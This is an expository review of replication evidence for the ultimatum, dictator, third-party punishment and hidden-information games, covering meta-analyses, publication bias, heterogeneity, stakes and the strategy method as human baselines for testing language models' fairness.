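# How well the human fairness experiments used to test AI have replicated

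## Four fairness games and what it means to replicate them

Behavioural economists study fairness by having strangers divide real money under simple rules. Four of their experiments have become standard: the ultimatum game (1982), the dictator game (1986), third-party punishment (2004) and the hidden-information game (2007). Researchers use each one to measure whether people will give up their own money for the sake of fairness, and how much. Since 2022, researchers have also given such games to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and compared the models' choices with people's. The human results serve as the baseline for this comparison, and the baseline is only as reliable as the experiments behind it. Some of those experiments have had many follow-ups in many countries, but others began with a few dozen people in one laboratory.

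### The rules of the four games

Below, a "purely selfish" player is one who cares only about her own payment and expects the other players to do the same.

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives $10, decides how much to give a second player, the recipient, and keeps the rest. The recipient has no say and cannot retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) notes that dictators have repeatedly given something in independent experiments, though the amounts depend heavily on the setting. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, called the game a workhorse. Economists often use it to find out how common "social preferences" are, meaning preferences about what other people get.

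In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejecting a $2 offer costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a purely selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount available, which is $1 if the players deal in whole dollars. But a selfish proposer who fears rejection may offer more. If he thinks a $2 offer has an even chance of being rejected, it earns him $4 on average, while a $4 offer that he considers safe earns him $6, so he will offer $4.

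Third-party punishment adds an observer to the dictator game. Suppose the dictator has $10 to divide and the observer has $5. After learning what the dictator gave, the observer may spend her money to fine the dictator, who loses $3 for each dollar she spends. If the dictator kept everything and the observer spends $2, the dictator ends with $4, the observer with $3, and the recipient still has nothing. A purely selfish observer spends nothing, so a purely selfish dictator who expects this gives nothing.

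In these last two games experimenters often use the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every case instead of reacting to one actual event. A responder marks "accept" or "reject" beside each possible offer from $0 to $10, and the proposer's real offer then determines which answer counts for payment. Experimenters therefore get responses to very low offers even if hardly any proposers make them. The drawback is that the responder judges an insulting offer without having received it. Two studies of the same game can differ in whether they use this method, so anyone comparing their results has to know which of them did.

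Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced the hidden-information game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The dictator chooses between two options whose effects on the recipient depend on a state of the world she does not see.

| | State 1: interests conflict | State 2: interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | dictator $6, recipient $1 | dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | dictator $5, recipient $5 | dictator $5, recipient $1 |

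The dictator knows that A pays her $6 and B pays her $5, and she can click a button to see the recipient's payments for free. A purely selfish dictator takes A in either state, so she doesn't need the button. A dictator who would give up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more has to click it, because if the two states are equally likely and she doesn't know which one she is in, the recipient gets $3 on average from either option. Declining free information about how one's choice affects someone else is called willful ignorance, and it lets her take the $6 without having decided to hurt anybody. A situation offers "moral wiggle room" when it lets people act selfishly without having to see themselves, or be seen, as unfair. To measure how much people use it, the experimenters had other dictators make the State 1 choice with all payments shown.

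The rules also explain why people who test AI agents borrow these games. An agent that bargains or allocates goods for somebody may treat others fairly only because it benefits from doing so, as when a customer comes back or the other side keeps negotiating. Its ordinary conduct does not show whether it would stay fair without that incentive. The dictator game removes the incentive, because a dictator gains nothing by sharing. If an agent makes generous offers as a proposer but gives nothing as a dictator, the tester learns that it made those offers to avoid rejection. The hidden-information game also tests whether the agent still cares about the outcome when it could easily avoid knowing it.

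### Levels, contrasts and kinds of replication

Researchers take two kinds of result from these games. A level is the amount of a behaviour in one condition, such as the average share that dictators give. A contrast is the difference in behaviour between two conditions that differ in one feature, such as the drop in giving when the procedure is made more anonymous. Levels are less likely than contrasts to hold in a different place or population, because anything that makes participants more or less generous changes the level directly. If it changes behaviour equally in both conditions, the contrast stays the same.

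*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reran the hidden-information game and analysed the choices of 213 people, compared with 35 in the original. Participants chose selfishly seven to nine percentage points less often than in the original in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions was similar, at 38 points compared with 36. The two studies therefore give different estimates of how many people are selfish but similar estimates of the effect of hiding the information.

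A direct replication repeats a study with the same design and new participants, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim with a changed design. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Ahumada and colleagues kept the payoffs and the button, but the recipient was a children's hospital instead of another participant, and each person made decisions in both conditions instead of one. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*, departed further from the original by running the game double-blind and changing the design to rule out other explanations of the behaviour, and they also confirmed the finding.

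The distinction between direct and conceptual replication matters most when a replication fails. When a direct replication fails, the original result may be wrong, or the two groups of people may have differed in a way nobody noticed. A failed conceptual replication may also be due to the change in design, and a defender of the original result can always point to that change. But a successful conceptual replication shows that the result does not depend on the original design.

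Even a direct replication involves a judgement about what counts as the same. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) argue that, strictly speaking, exact replication does not exist. They give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus the original claim was about. The fairness games raise the same sort of question on a smaller scale. Ten dollars bought more in 1986 than it does now, and a student in a laboratory with the other players in the next room is in a slightly different position from an online worker who has only the experimenter's word that the recipient exists.

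Tyner and colleagues warn that an effect can replicate well and still not mean what its discoverers thought, because the original and the repeat can share the same flaw. This warning is especially relevant here. Hardly anyone disputes that dictators give, but Dana, Weber and Kuang disputed that the giving shows concern for a fair outcome. They concluded that many of their participants had behaved fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Repeating the ordinary dictator game could not have settled which motive explains the giving.

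### Why small studies overstate effects

Journals have long preferred results that pass a significance test. A difference passes at the usual 5% level if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when no true difference exists. A small study usually has to observe a large difference to pass, so the small studies that do pass overestimate the true difference on average, even if nobody cheats.

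Suppose a change to the dictator game truly lowers giving by 5 percentage points, and individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 50 dictators in each condition, the estimated difference has a standard error of 5 points (the standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth). To pass the significance test, the estimate has to be about twice its standard error, here 9.8 points, so a study that estimated the effect exactly right would fail. About one study in six passes, because chance inflated its estimate, and the passing estimates average about 12.5 points, two and a half times the true effect. With 500 dictators in each condition, the threshold drops to 3.1 points, almost nine studies in ten pass, and their estimates average 5.3 points.

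If only statistically significant studies are published, readers of the small ones will think the effect is more than twice its real size. A team that plans a replication around the published effect size will then recruit too few people, and may well fail to replicate an effect that exists. Loose research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, make the problem worse.

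This affects levels much less. An average gift of 25% does not have to pass a statistical test to be published, and an average of 30% would have been just as publishable.

### What an average of many studies leaves out

The usual remedy for small studies is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If all the studies were measuring the same true value, each would get a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error. But studies of human behaviour usually show heterogeneity, which is variation beyond what sampling error explains. For example, students in one city may really give more than students in another, or one set of instructions may really draw larger offers. The analyst then estimates the standard deviation of the true study means, τ, and uses the weight 1/(s² + τ²). This formula rightly removes much of the advantage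 of very large studies, because even a perfect measurement in one laboratory doesn't show how much results vary between laboratories.

Heterogeneity between studies requires distinguishing two intervals. As an invented example, suppose a meta-analysis of ultimatum games estimates the mean offer at 40% of the sum, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the true means of the individual studies vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 points.

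- The 95% confidence interval of the average is 40 ± 1.96 × 1, or about 38% to 42%.
- The 95% prediction interval is 40 ± 1.96 × √(1² + 6²), or about 28% to 52%.

The confidence interval is a range for the average result across all studies of this kind, while the prediction interval is a range for the true result of a new, comparable study. More data can narrow the confidence interval without limit but barely narrow the prediction interval. Even with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, the prediction interval would still run from about 28% to 52%. An AI agent's offer of 48% would therefore fall far outside the confidence interval without showing that the agent is more generous than people, because many ordinary groups of people would offer as much.

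Many meta-analysts report heterogeneity as I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain. I² is a poor guide to how widely results differ. In the invented example, it would be 80% if every study had a standard error of 3 points and 97% if every study had a standard error of 1 point, although the laboratories would differ by the same amount in both cases. The useful figure for a baseline is τ, or the prediction interval derived from it.

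Averaging studies does not by itself correct for publication bias, which arises when striking results are more likely to be published. If studies with dull results go unpublished, a meta-analysis of the rest gives a precise but biased estimate. The selection is strong. Tyner and colleagues collected the outcomes in 200 papers, whether significant or not, and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066, or 90%, were significant. Meta-analysts look for signs of missing studies, especially a pattern of small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, and try to correct for the bias, but the corrections depend on assumptions about unseen results. On the whole, publication bias is the main danger when estimating contrasts, while heterogeneity is the main danger when estimating levels.

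### What the large replication projects lead one to expect

Several teams have repeated large sets of published findings, with samples big enough to detect most effects of the original size. Their results give a rough idea of how much to trust a published contrast that no one has yet repeated.

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the most important finding from each of the 18 between-subject laboratory experiments (those that compare separate groups of people) published in two leading economics journals from 2011 to 2014. Eleven of the 18 (61%) again showed a significant effect in the same direction, compared with about 92% expected if all the original effects had been real and accurately measured. Two other measures gave higher rates. In 67% of cases the original estimate lay inside the replication's confidence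 interval, and 83% of the replications fell within a prediction interval that allows for sampling error in both studies but not for heterogeneity. A fair summary is that about two thirds of the findings replicated. The effects in the replications averaged 66% of their original size. Of the seven replications that failed, four found effects close to zero and three came close to succeeding.

Seven of the eight experiments with an original p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with only four of the ten with weaker evidence. Camerer and colleagues suggest that the overall replication rate was helped by experimental economists' practice of paying participants substantial sums and not deceiving them, and by their long-standing habit of publishing their instructions so that others could copy the design.

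Online experiments did slightly worse. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) started with 41 social science experiments that had been run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and published in one journal between 2015 and 2018. They had 162 social scientists bet on which would replicate, then repeated the 12 the bettors were most confident in, the 12 they were least confident in, and two chosen at random. Fourteen of the 26 (54%) replicated, ten from the high-confidence group and four from the low-confidence group. Because most of the 26 came from the two ends of the ranking, the 54% may not hold for all 41, although the bettors' average forecast was almost the same for both sets. The replication effects averaged 45% of the original effects. Even among the 14 that replicated,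 the average was about 70%, so the overstatement described on the previous pages also affects findings that are probably true.

Tyner and colleagues' project is by far the widest. It covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across the social and behavioural sciences. By the test of significance and direction, 49% of the papers and 55% of the claims replicated. The median effect, as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Economics had the lowest rate of the six fields, 42.5% of 24 papers, but the differences between fields were no larger than chance could produce. The economics category also includes finance and quantitative work of any kind, not only laboratory games. The 42.5% does not really conflict with the 61% that Camerer and colleagues found, because the two samples were only 24 and 18 papers.

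Tyner and colleagues also scored their replications by 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that an inflated original effect will usually fail. The highest comes from pooling the original result with the replication, so an inflated original effect also inflates the pooled estimate. A claim that a study replicated is therefore incomplete without the criterion used.

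None of the three samples includes the founding reports of the four games. All three teams repeated claims that had passed a statistical test, not averages, so their figures don't show how likely an average is to replicate. For a single contrast from a good journal, a reasonable starting estimate is a roughly even chance of a significant replication, with an effect perhaps half as large as the original. By that standard, the original hidden-information contrast looked less likely than most to replicate, because it came from 35 people and had a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05. Ahumada and colleagues found it again at nearly full size, but two other well-known experiments on excuses for selfishness, which they repeated with the same pool of students, produced clearly weaker effects than the originals. When a finding has replications of its own, those should count for more than the general odds.

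## Ultimatum offers and rejections since 1982

The ultimatum game is the oldest of the four. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) covers two decades of experiments from 25 countries. Proposers usually offer far more than the minimum, and responders reject some offers. This basic pattern has been tested so many times that we can judge whether it is real without relying on the general odds that a study replicates. It is harder to decide which number from these experiments can serve as a baseline.

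### The first experiment

The economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first ultimatum game results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). They wanted to study bargaining and to document the limits of the usual assumptions that people are rational and materially selfish. Proposers had 4 to 10 German marks to divide. According to Oosterbeek and colleagues, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4, or 30%. The recorded rejection rate of 9.52% matches two refusals in 21 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 30%.

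The refusals were more surprising than the offers. An offer of 37% is far above the minimum, but a selfish proposer who feared a refusal might also make it. The responder moves last, so if she chooses nothing over 1.20 marks, the reason cannot be a wrong guess about how the other player will react.

### What 75 results have in common

Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers. A paper with players in several cities could contribute several results. They included only standard two-player games played for real money, in which proposers could choose their offers more or less freely. They excluded games in which groups decided or the players knew each other's names. In the published version, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) report that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of the offers, the two figures that later writers usually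 cite.

Publication bias is less of a concern here than for most findings, because most of the 37 papers studied a variation on the game and used the standard version as a benchmark. The standard version's result did not have to be striking for the paper to be published.

Heterogeneity is the larger problem. The average offers ran from 26% to 58%, with a standard deviation of 5.85 points. The 95% confidence interval for the overall average is therefore narrow, about 39% to 42%, but a new study could easily find an average offer anywhere between 29% and 52%. (That range is slightly too wide for a true prediction interval, because it includes the sampling error of each study. The papers seldom reported how much individual offers varied, so nobody can subtract it exactly.)

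Rejection rates differ more, ranging from 0% to 40% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The average study had about 32 pairs of players, so if the true rate were 16% everywhere, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The remaining variation between studies has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, about half the average rate.

Oosterbeek and colleagues regressed both figures on the features of the studies to find out where the variation comes from. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

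| Feature of the study | Average offer | Rejection rate, at the same average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum larger by 1% of yearly GDP per head | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Strategy method | +2.3 | +12.6 |
| Players new to the game | +2.9 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Economics students | −0.5 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Average offer higher by 1 point | – | −0.5 |

Half the experiments with a reported sum used $10 or less. For the United States, 1% of GDP per head was about $180 on the income figure in the data, so ordinary differences in the sum hardly matter. The largest sum was almost 18% of a year's GDP per head. Going from the smallest sum to the largest lowers the predicted offer by less than six points and the predicted rejection rate by about 18 points, but few studies used sums near the top of that range.

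The evidence that the strategy method and experience affect offers is weak, with both effects significant only at the 10% level. According to the regression and the abstract, experienced proposers offer less, although one sentence in the working paper's conclusion states that repeated play raises offers. Together with the year of publication, all these features account for only 14% of the variation in offers and 34% of the variation in rejection rates. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but responders' behavior did, and small-scale societies differ even more.

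### The probability of rejection at each offer

The 16% rejection rate is a poor baseline because it depends on proposers as much as on responders. If every proposer in a group offers half, almost nobody will refuse, and the group will look tolerant even if all its members would have refused an offer of a quarter. A sound baseline for responders is the probability of rejection at each size of offer.

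The best estimate of that curve comes from Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. They pooled 1,496 responses from eleven papers in which responders reacted to an actual offer, leaving out the largest sums in three of the papers. They then fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped formula for a probability that depends on some quantity. If x is the share offered, from 0 to 1, the fitted probability of acceptance is

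P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.035 − 7.463x)).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the rejection rate.

| Share offered | Estimated rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% |

Rejection and acceptance are equally likely at an offer of about 14%.

Of the 1,496 responses behind these figures, 71% came from India, Indonesia and Slovakia, and 38% came from a single Slovak experiment. Players in that experiment each answered many offers, so the responses contain less information than they would if each had come from a different person. The pooled fit also has no term for differences between groups, so it gives an average curve but no prediction interval.

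The formula also forces the curve to be smooth, but real behaviour probably changes abruptly at the equal split. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used about 20,000 observations from 2,000 standardised classroom experiments on market trading and ultimatum bargaining. This was enough data to show that responders accept equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal offers. Responders seem to treat 50% as a separate category, not just as slightly more than 48%. The classroom results were broadly consistent across countries and cultures, which supports the general shape of responder behaviour but not these particular percentages.

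Two invented groups of 100 pairs show what the overall rate conceals. Responders in both follow the curve exactly.

- In the first group, 70 proposers offer 50% and 30 offer 40%. Responders refuse about 4 of the equal splits and 4 of the others, so the overall rejection rate is 8%.
- In the second group, 50 proposers offer 40%, 30 offer 20% and 20 offer 10%. Responders refuse about 6, 12 and 11 of these, so the overall rate is 29%.

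Responders in the two groups are equally strict, but someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that the second group's are much stricter. Adjusting for the average offer does not solve the problem. If everybody offers 30%, responders on this curve refuse 23% of the offers. If half the proposers offer 50% and half offer 10%, the average offer is still 30%, but responders refuse about 32%.

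The same problem arises when someone tests a language model as a responder, because the tester chooses the offers. A model that received one offer at each step from 0% to 50% in the table, and rejected each at the human rate, would reject 35% on average. Compared with the often-cited 16%, it would seem to reject offers about twice as often as people do.

A proposer with $10 who knows the curve and cares only about money maximises her expected earnings, at $5.40, by offering about a third. The average offer of 40% earns her $5.25, about 15 cents less, and an equal split earns $4.68. A selfish proposer who dislikes risk might gladly give up the 15 cents for a better chance of acceptance, so ultimatum offers are weak evidence of generosity. The lower offers in the dictator game, where the proposer has no refusal to fear, also support this conclusion.

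### Asking for a decision in advance

The curve above describes responders who faced an actual offer. Under the strategy method, responders often name the lowest amount they would accept instead. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies of this kind, with 2,545 responders. More of them set their minimum between 25% and 50% than below 25%, which implies that a majority would have refused an offer of 20%. The fitted rejection rate at 20% is only 39% among responders who faced an actual offer.

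This difference may explain a disagreement about low offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of the ultimatum and dictator games, reports that most recipients reject offers of 20% or less. Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, also put the rejection rate above one half for offers of around 10% to 20%. Both claims fit the strategy-method data well but fit the direct responses only at the lower end of the range.

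Oosterbeek and colleagues' regression also shows a higher rejection rate under the strategy method, by 12.6 points, but this estimate is based on very little data. Only 12 of the 75 results used the method, and nine results had no rejection rate because strategy-method papers tend to report the average minimum instead. If all nine are among the 12, as this explanation implies, the estimate depends on only three strategy-method experiments. The pooled data from Akdeniz and van Veelen are much better evidence that the difference is large, although they too compare different studies with different participants, so something other than the method may explain part of it.

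It is less clear why the method matters. In a 1990 survey, Güth and Tietz suggested that it makes responders give more weight to fairness, perhaps because a responder who has to name a limit thinks about the whole range of possible splits. Another possible reason is that a responder who doubts that anyone will offer her 10% gives up almost nothing, on average, by promising to refuse it. There are two human baselines for responders, one for each procedure, and they differ most at the low offers where fairness is at stake.

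### Experience

In most of these experiments, people played only once, or the meta-analysis counted only their first round. Some experimenters had people play repeatedly, with a new stranger each time so that nobody could build a reputation. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven such papers. As responders gained experience, they became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones.

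Because experience raises rejections of low offers and lowers rejections of high ones, it can leave the overall rejection rate unchanged. This resolves an apparent conflict with Oosterbeek and colleagues, who found no significant effect of experience on that rate. The pooled curve includes many responses from repeated play in Slovakia, so it is probably somewhat steeper than the curve for complete beginners.

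Cooper and Dutcher also found that individual responders were less likely to accept an offer if the previous one they received was larger. For example, someone who has just received 50% from one stranger is less likely to accept 30% from the next. Many language-model tests present a series of offers to the same model in one conversation. The comparable human data would come from repeated play and take the order of offers into account.

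### Higher stakes

These results may not show how people bargain when much more than $10 is at stake. To test this, experimenters have mainly gone to places where their money is worth more. In Slovakia, Slonim and Roth used sums from 60 to 1,500 crowns, the largest worth about 25 hours' wages. Proposers offered about the same share at every level, while responders refused less often as the sums rose. Other early studies of stakes found the same pattern.

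*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen and colleagues, 2011) tested much larger sums. Participants in northeast India played for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. A day's wage there was around 100 rupees, so the top sum was worth some 200 days' pay, and refusing 20% of it would have meant giving up 40 days' wages. At the high stakes, proposers offered significantly smaller shares, and responders accepted these low offers more often. When Akdeniz and van Veelen put the large sums from all three high-stakes studies back into their data, the general pattern of rejections stayed similar, so people still reject some offers when the stakes are high.

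*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 31 comparisons between offers at low and high stakes, taken from 21 papers with a total of 3,233 participants. It excludes comparisons that used hypothetical money or money the players had earned. It measures each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average offers divided by the standard deviation of individual offers. A positive d means that people offer a smaller share when more is at stake.

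| | Ultimatum game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 13 | 18 |
| Average effect (d) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Median high stake | $100 | $20 |

Stakes made practically no difference to offers in the ultimatum game, but higher stakes slightly reduced gifts in the dictator game. If individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.14 standard deviations means that people give about 3.5 points less. The dictator studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The reported heterogeneity implies a prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the true effect in a new study could well be zero or moderately large.

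Larney and colleagues had expected stakes to matter more in the dictator game, because an ultimatum proposer with a large sum also has more to lose from a refusal. The estimated effect was larger in the dictator game, but the difference (0.12) was not significant. Dictators seemed to respond more when the gap between low and high stakes was wider. On the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in stakes corresponds to an effect of 0.44. The line is based on 18 comparisons, and the correlation is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The two comparisons with a hundredfold increase, each with 45 people, gave effects of 1.10 and −0.10.

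Publication bias probably did not distort the averages much, since small studies did not report systematically different effects from large ones. Early researchers also had reason to welcome null results, which reassured them that their cheap experiments were representative.

Small stakes therefore distort a baseline for ultimatum offers only slightly, at least up to $100 or so. Larney and colleagues did not study responders, however. In the regression by Oosterbeek and colleagues and in individual experiments, responders consistently refused less often when more money was at stake. A human rejection curve from $10 games probably overstates how often people would refuse the same shares of a month's wages.

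### What a refusal expresses

Researchers agree on the pattern of rejections much more than on the motive, but at least some responders refuse on purpose rather than out of confusion. People who cared only about money but made mistakes would still accept a positive offer more often than they refused it, since accepting always pays more. They would make the most mistakes when the least was at stake, and at an offer of zero they would be equally likely to accept or refuse. Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this explanation against their data and rejected it. Their fitted curve is below 50% acceptance for every offer under 14%. The strategy-method data, in which responders state the lowest offer they would accept, are also evidence against it. Confused but selfish people would most often set that minimum at or near zero, and higher minimums would be steadily rarer, but the responses don't follow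 this pattern.

The best-known account of that purpose is inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt put into a formula in 1999. A responder who accepts a share x of the money, where x is below one half, gains x but suffers from being behind by 1 − 2x. If α is the weight she puts on being behind, accepting is worth x − α(1 − 2x) to her and refusing is worth 0. She therefore accepts when

x ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

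With α = 0.5, the responder refuses any offer below 25% of the total, and with α = 1, any offer below a third. She never refuses an equal split, however large α is. Differences in α explain why refusals become rarer as offers rise and why people differ in the lowest offer they accept.

In this formula, though, only the final amounts matter, so it should make no difference who or what chose the split, what else the proposer could have done, or what the responder expected. Multiplying the sum by 100 multiplies both the gain and the suffering by 100, so the minimum share the responder accepts should not change either. Experiments have contradicted these implications.

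In a 1995 experiment, Blount found that responders were more willing to accept low offers from a computer than the same offers from a person. Falk and colleagues (2003) kept a human proposer but changed which offers she could choose from, and this also changed how often responders refused the same split. An $8–$2 division looks mean if the proposer could have chosen $5–$5, and less so if her only alternative was to keep everything. The two experiments are conceptual replications of each other, since they vary the proposer's responsibility for the outcome in different ways. Together they support the view that responders refuse offers partly to punish the proposer's intention. Researchers testing AI agents therefore can't safely assume that people will respond to an offer they know comes from a machine as they would to one from a human.

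Responders' expectations also affect which offers they accept. Vavra and colleagues had 62 participants in the Netherlands each respond to 180 offers of a share of €20. Before every five offers, participants saw a chart of what the next group of proposers had supposedly offered in an earlier experiment. The charts differed in the average offer and in how much the offers varied. Participants accepted a given offer more often when they expected low offers, and they were more willing to accept the lowest offers when they expected offers to vary widely. Half the participants clearly changed their decisions with the charts, 39% refused some offers without clearly following the charts, and 11% accepted everything. The test for counting someone in the first group was demanding, so the 50% is more likely too low than too high.

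Sanfey had already reported a similar result in 2009: people led to expect fair offers rejected more of an identical set than people led to expect unfair ones. The previous-offer effect in Cooper and Dutcher's data is also consistent with a role for expectations, since a generous offer raises what a responder expects next. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that their data best fitted models of reciprocity, in which people repay kind and unkind treatment. Expectations and reciprocity are hard to separate, because people judge whether an offer is unkind partly by what others usually offer.

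The rejection curve is therefore not a fixed human trait. Before they saw any charts, participants in the Dutch experiment expected an average offer of €8.50 out of €20, or 42.5%, close to the 40% that proposers actually offer. People seem to know the local custom and judge offers against it, so the curve should be expected to differ where the custom does.

On a last account, refusals are a habit from ordinary life, where people deal with each other repeatedly and anyone who accepts bad offers can expect more of them. If the simplest version is right, players who meet a stranger in every round should gradually learn that refusing earns them nothing, and stop. Cooper and Dutcher found instead that players refused low offers more often as they gained experience. This is weaker evidence against versions in which a few rounds of learning can't change the disposition to refuse. Akdeniz and van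 Veelen favour one of these, in which each refusal leaves the responder worse off, but being disposed to refuse is an advantage whenever proposers can sometimes recognise such people and make them better offers.

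## Dictator giving since 1986

Most dictators give something even though, unlike in the ultimatum game, the recipient cannot refuse. They give less than ultimatum proposers offer, and the amount depends on design details that experimenters long treated as unimportant.

### The first experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the first dictator game in 1986, in a cruder form than economists use now. According to Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, students were given $20 and had to either keep $18 and give $2 to an anonymous fellow student, or split the money equally. Seventy-six percent chose the equal split.

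Later dictators were much less generous, and the design probably explains most of the difference. A student who would have liked to give $5 had to choose between giving $2 and giving $10. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) also point out in *Dictator game giving* that each student had only about a 5% chance of receiving any money, so choosing the equal split of $10 instead of keeping $18 cost 40 cents on average.

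In a second stage, students could take $6 and give $6 to someone who had chosen the uneven split, or take $5 and give $5 to someone who had chosen the even split. Most (74%) gave up the extra dollar, which makes this stage a forerunner of the third-party punishment experiments.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the dictator game and the ultimatum game side by side to test whether a taste for fairness alone could explain ultimatum offers. If it could, dictators would give as much as proposers offer. When the players were paid, the two games produced significantly different results, so fairness could not be the whole explanation. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 did not change this.

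Bolton and colleagues report that in the $10 dictator game, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. In the same study, Forsythe and colleagues ran the $5 dictator game in April and again in September, and the gifts followed the same pattern both times. Dictators who divided imaginary money chose differently from those who divided real money, and the ultimatum game results replicated only when the players were paid.

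In the meta-analyses, ultimatum proposers offer about 40% on average and dictators give about 28%, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. About 70% of the average ultimatum offer would therefore remain if nobody could refuse it. These averages come from different studies with different participants, so the side-by-side experiment is better evidence that the gap exists, though the meta-analyses are better evidence of its size. The gap also varies between populations. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 ultimatum game results with 144 dictator game results and finds weaker evidence for a difference in less developed countries.

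### An average that fits few people

The 28% figure comes from *Dictator games* (Engel 2011), the meta-analysis that most later researchers cite. It covers 616 treatments (versions of the game within a study) from 129 papers published between 1992 and 2009. According to Lehtinen's summary, dictators gave 28.35% of the money on average, with about 36% giving nothing, about 17% giving exactly half, and 5.4% giving everything.

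Nearly six in ten dictators therefore made one of three choices, each more than 20 points from the average. Most of the others gave something, but less than half. A language model that gave 28% every time would match the human average but behave unlike most people.

The average has held up well. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, collected the individual choices of 11,829 dictators whose recipient was another person, and they gave 28.2% on average. In Flage (2024), *Taking games*, average giving in the ordinary dictator games used for comparison was 27.5%. Some experiments may appear in more than one of these collections, but the overlap can't explain the agreement, because the average paper in the data of Bilén and colleagues dates from 2014, well after Engel's collection ends.

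Since so many people give nothing, an analyst has to decide what a gift of zero means. Engel used two kinds of model that answer this differently. A hurdle model assumes that a dictator first decides whether to give at all and then, if so, how much. The average gift is then a product:

average gift = share who give × average gift among those who give.

With Engel's figures, this is 64% × 44% = 28%, so people who give anything give close to half on average. The formula also shows why two groups with the same average can behave quite differently. The average is 20% if everyone gives a fifth, but it is also 20% if 40% of people give half and the other 60% are selfish and give nothing.

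A Tobit model assumes instead that each dictator has a single preferred gift, g*, which may lie outside the range that the game allows. The observed gift, as a share of the money, is

- 0 if g* is below 0
- g* if g* is between 0 and 1
- 1 if g* is above 1.

On this assumption, some people who give nothing would take money from the recipient if the rules allowed it. The choice of model can change the size of an effect considerably. In the data of Bilén and colleagues, an ordinary regression showed that women gave about 2 percentage points more than men. A Tobit model estimated the difference in what they wanted to give at about 4 points, because more men than women gave nothing and the model treats some of those people as having wanted to take.

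### What raises and lowers giving

Engel also looked at which features of an experiment go with larger or smaller gifts. Most experimenters had to fix many details they did not intend to study, such as the number of rounds. Because these details differed between papers, he could estimate their effects. The table lists the main results from the regressions on study averages, as Lehtinen reports them.

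| Feature of the game | Average gift |
|---|---|
| The recipient is a charity or seems deserving | larger |
| The experimenter multiplies whatever the dictator gives | larger |
| There are several recipients | larger for each recipient |
| The dictator earned the money | smaller |
| The recipient also has money of her own | smaller |
| The dictator plays several times | smaller |
| The recipient doesn't know that a dictator decided her payment | smaller |
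| The experimenter can't tell who gave what | no clear difference |
| The money is imaginary | no clear difference |

Most of these features explain less than a tenth of the variation between results. The estimates also compare experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one feature at a time. (Larger sums reduce giving slightly, as the studies of stakes in both games found.)

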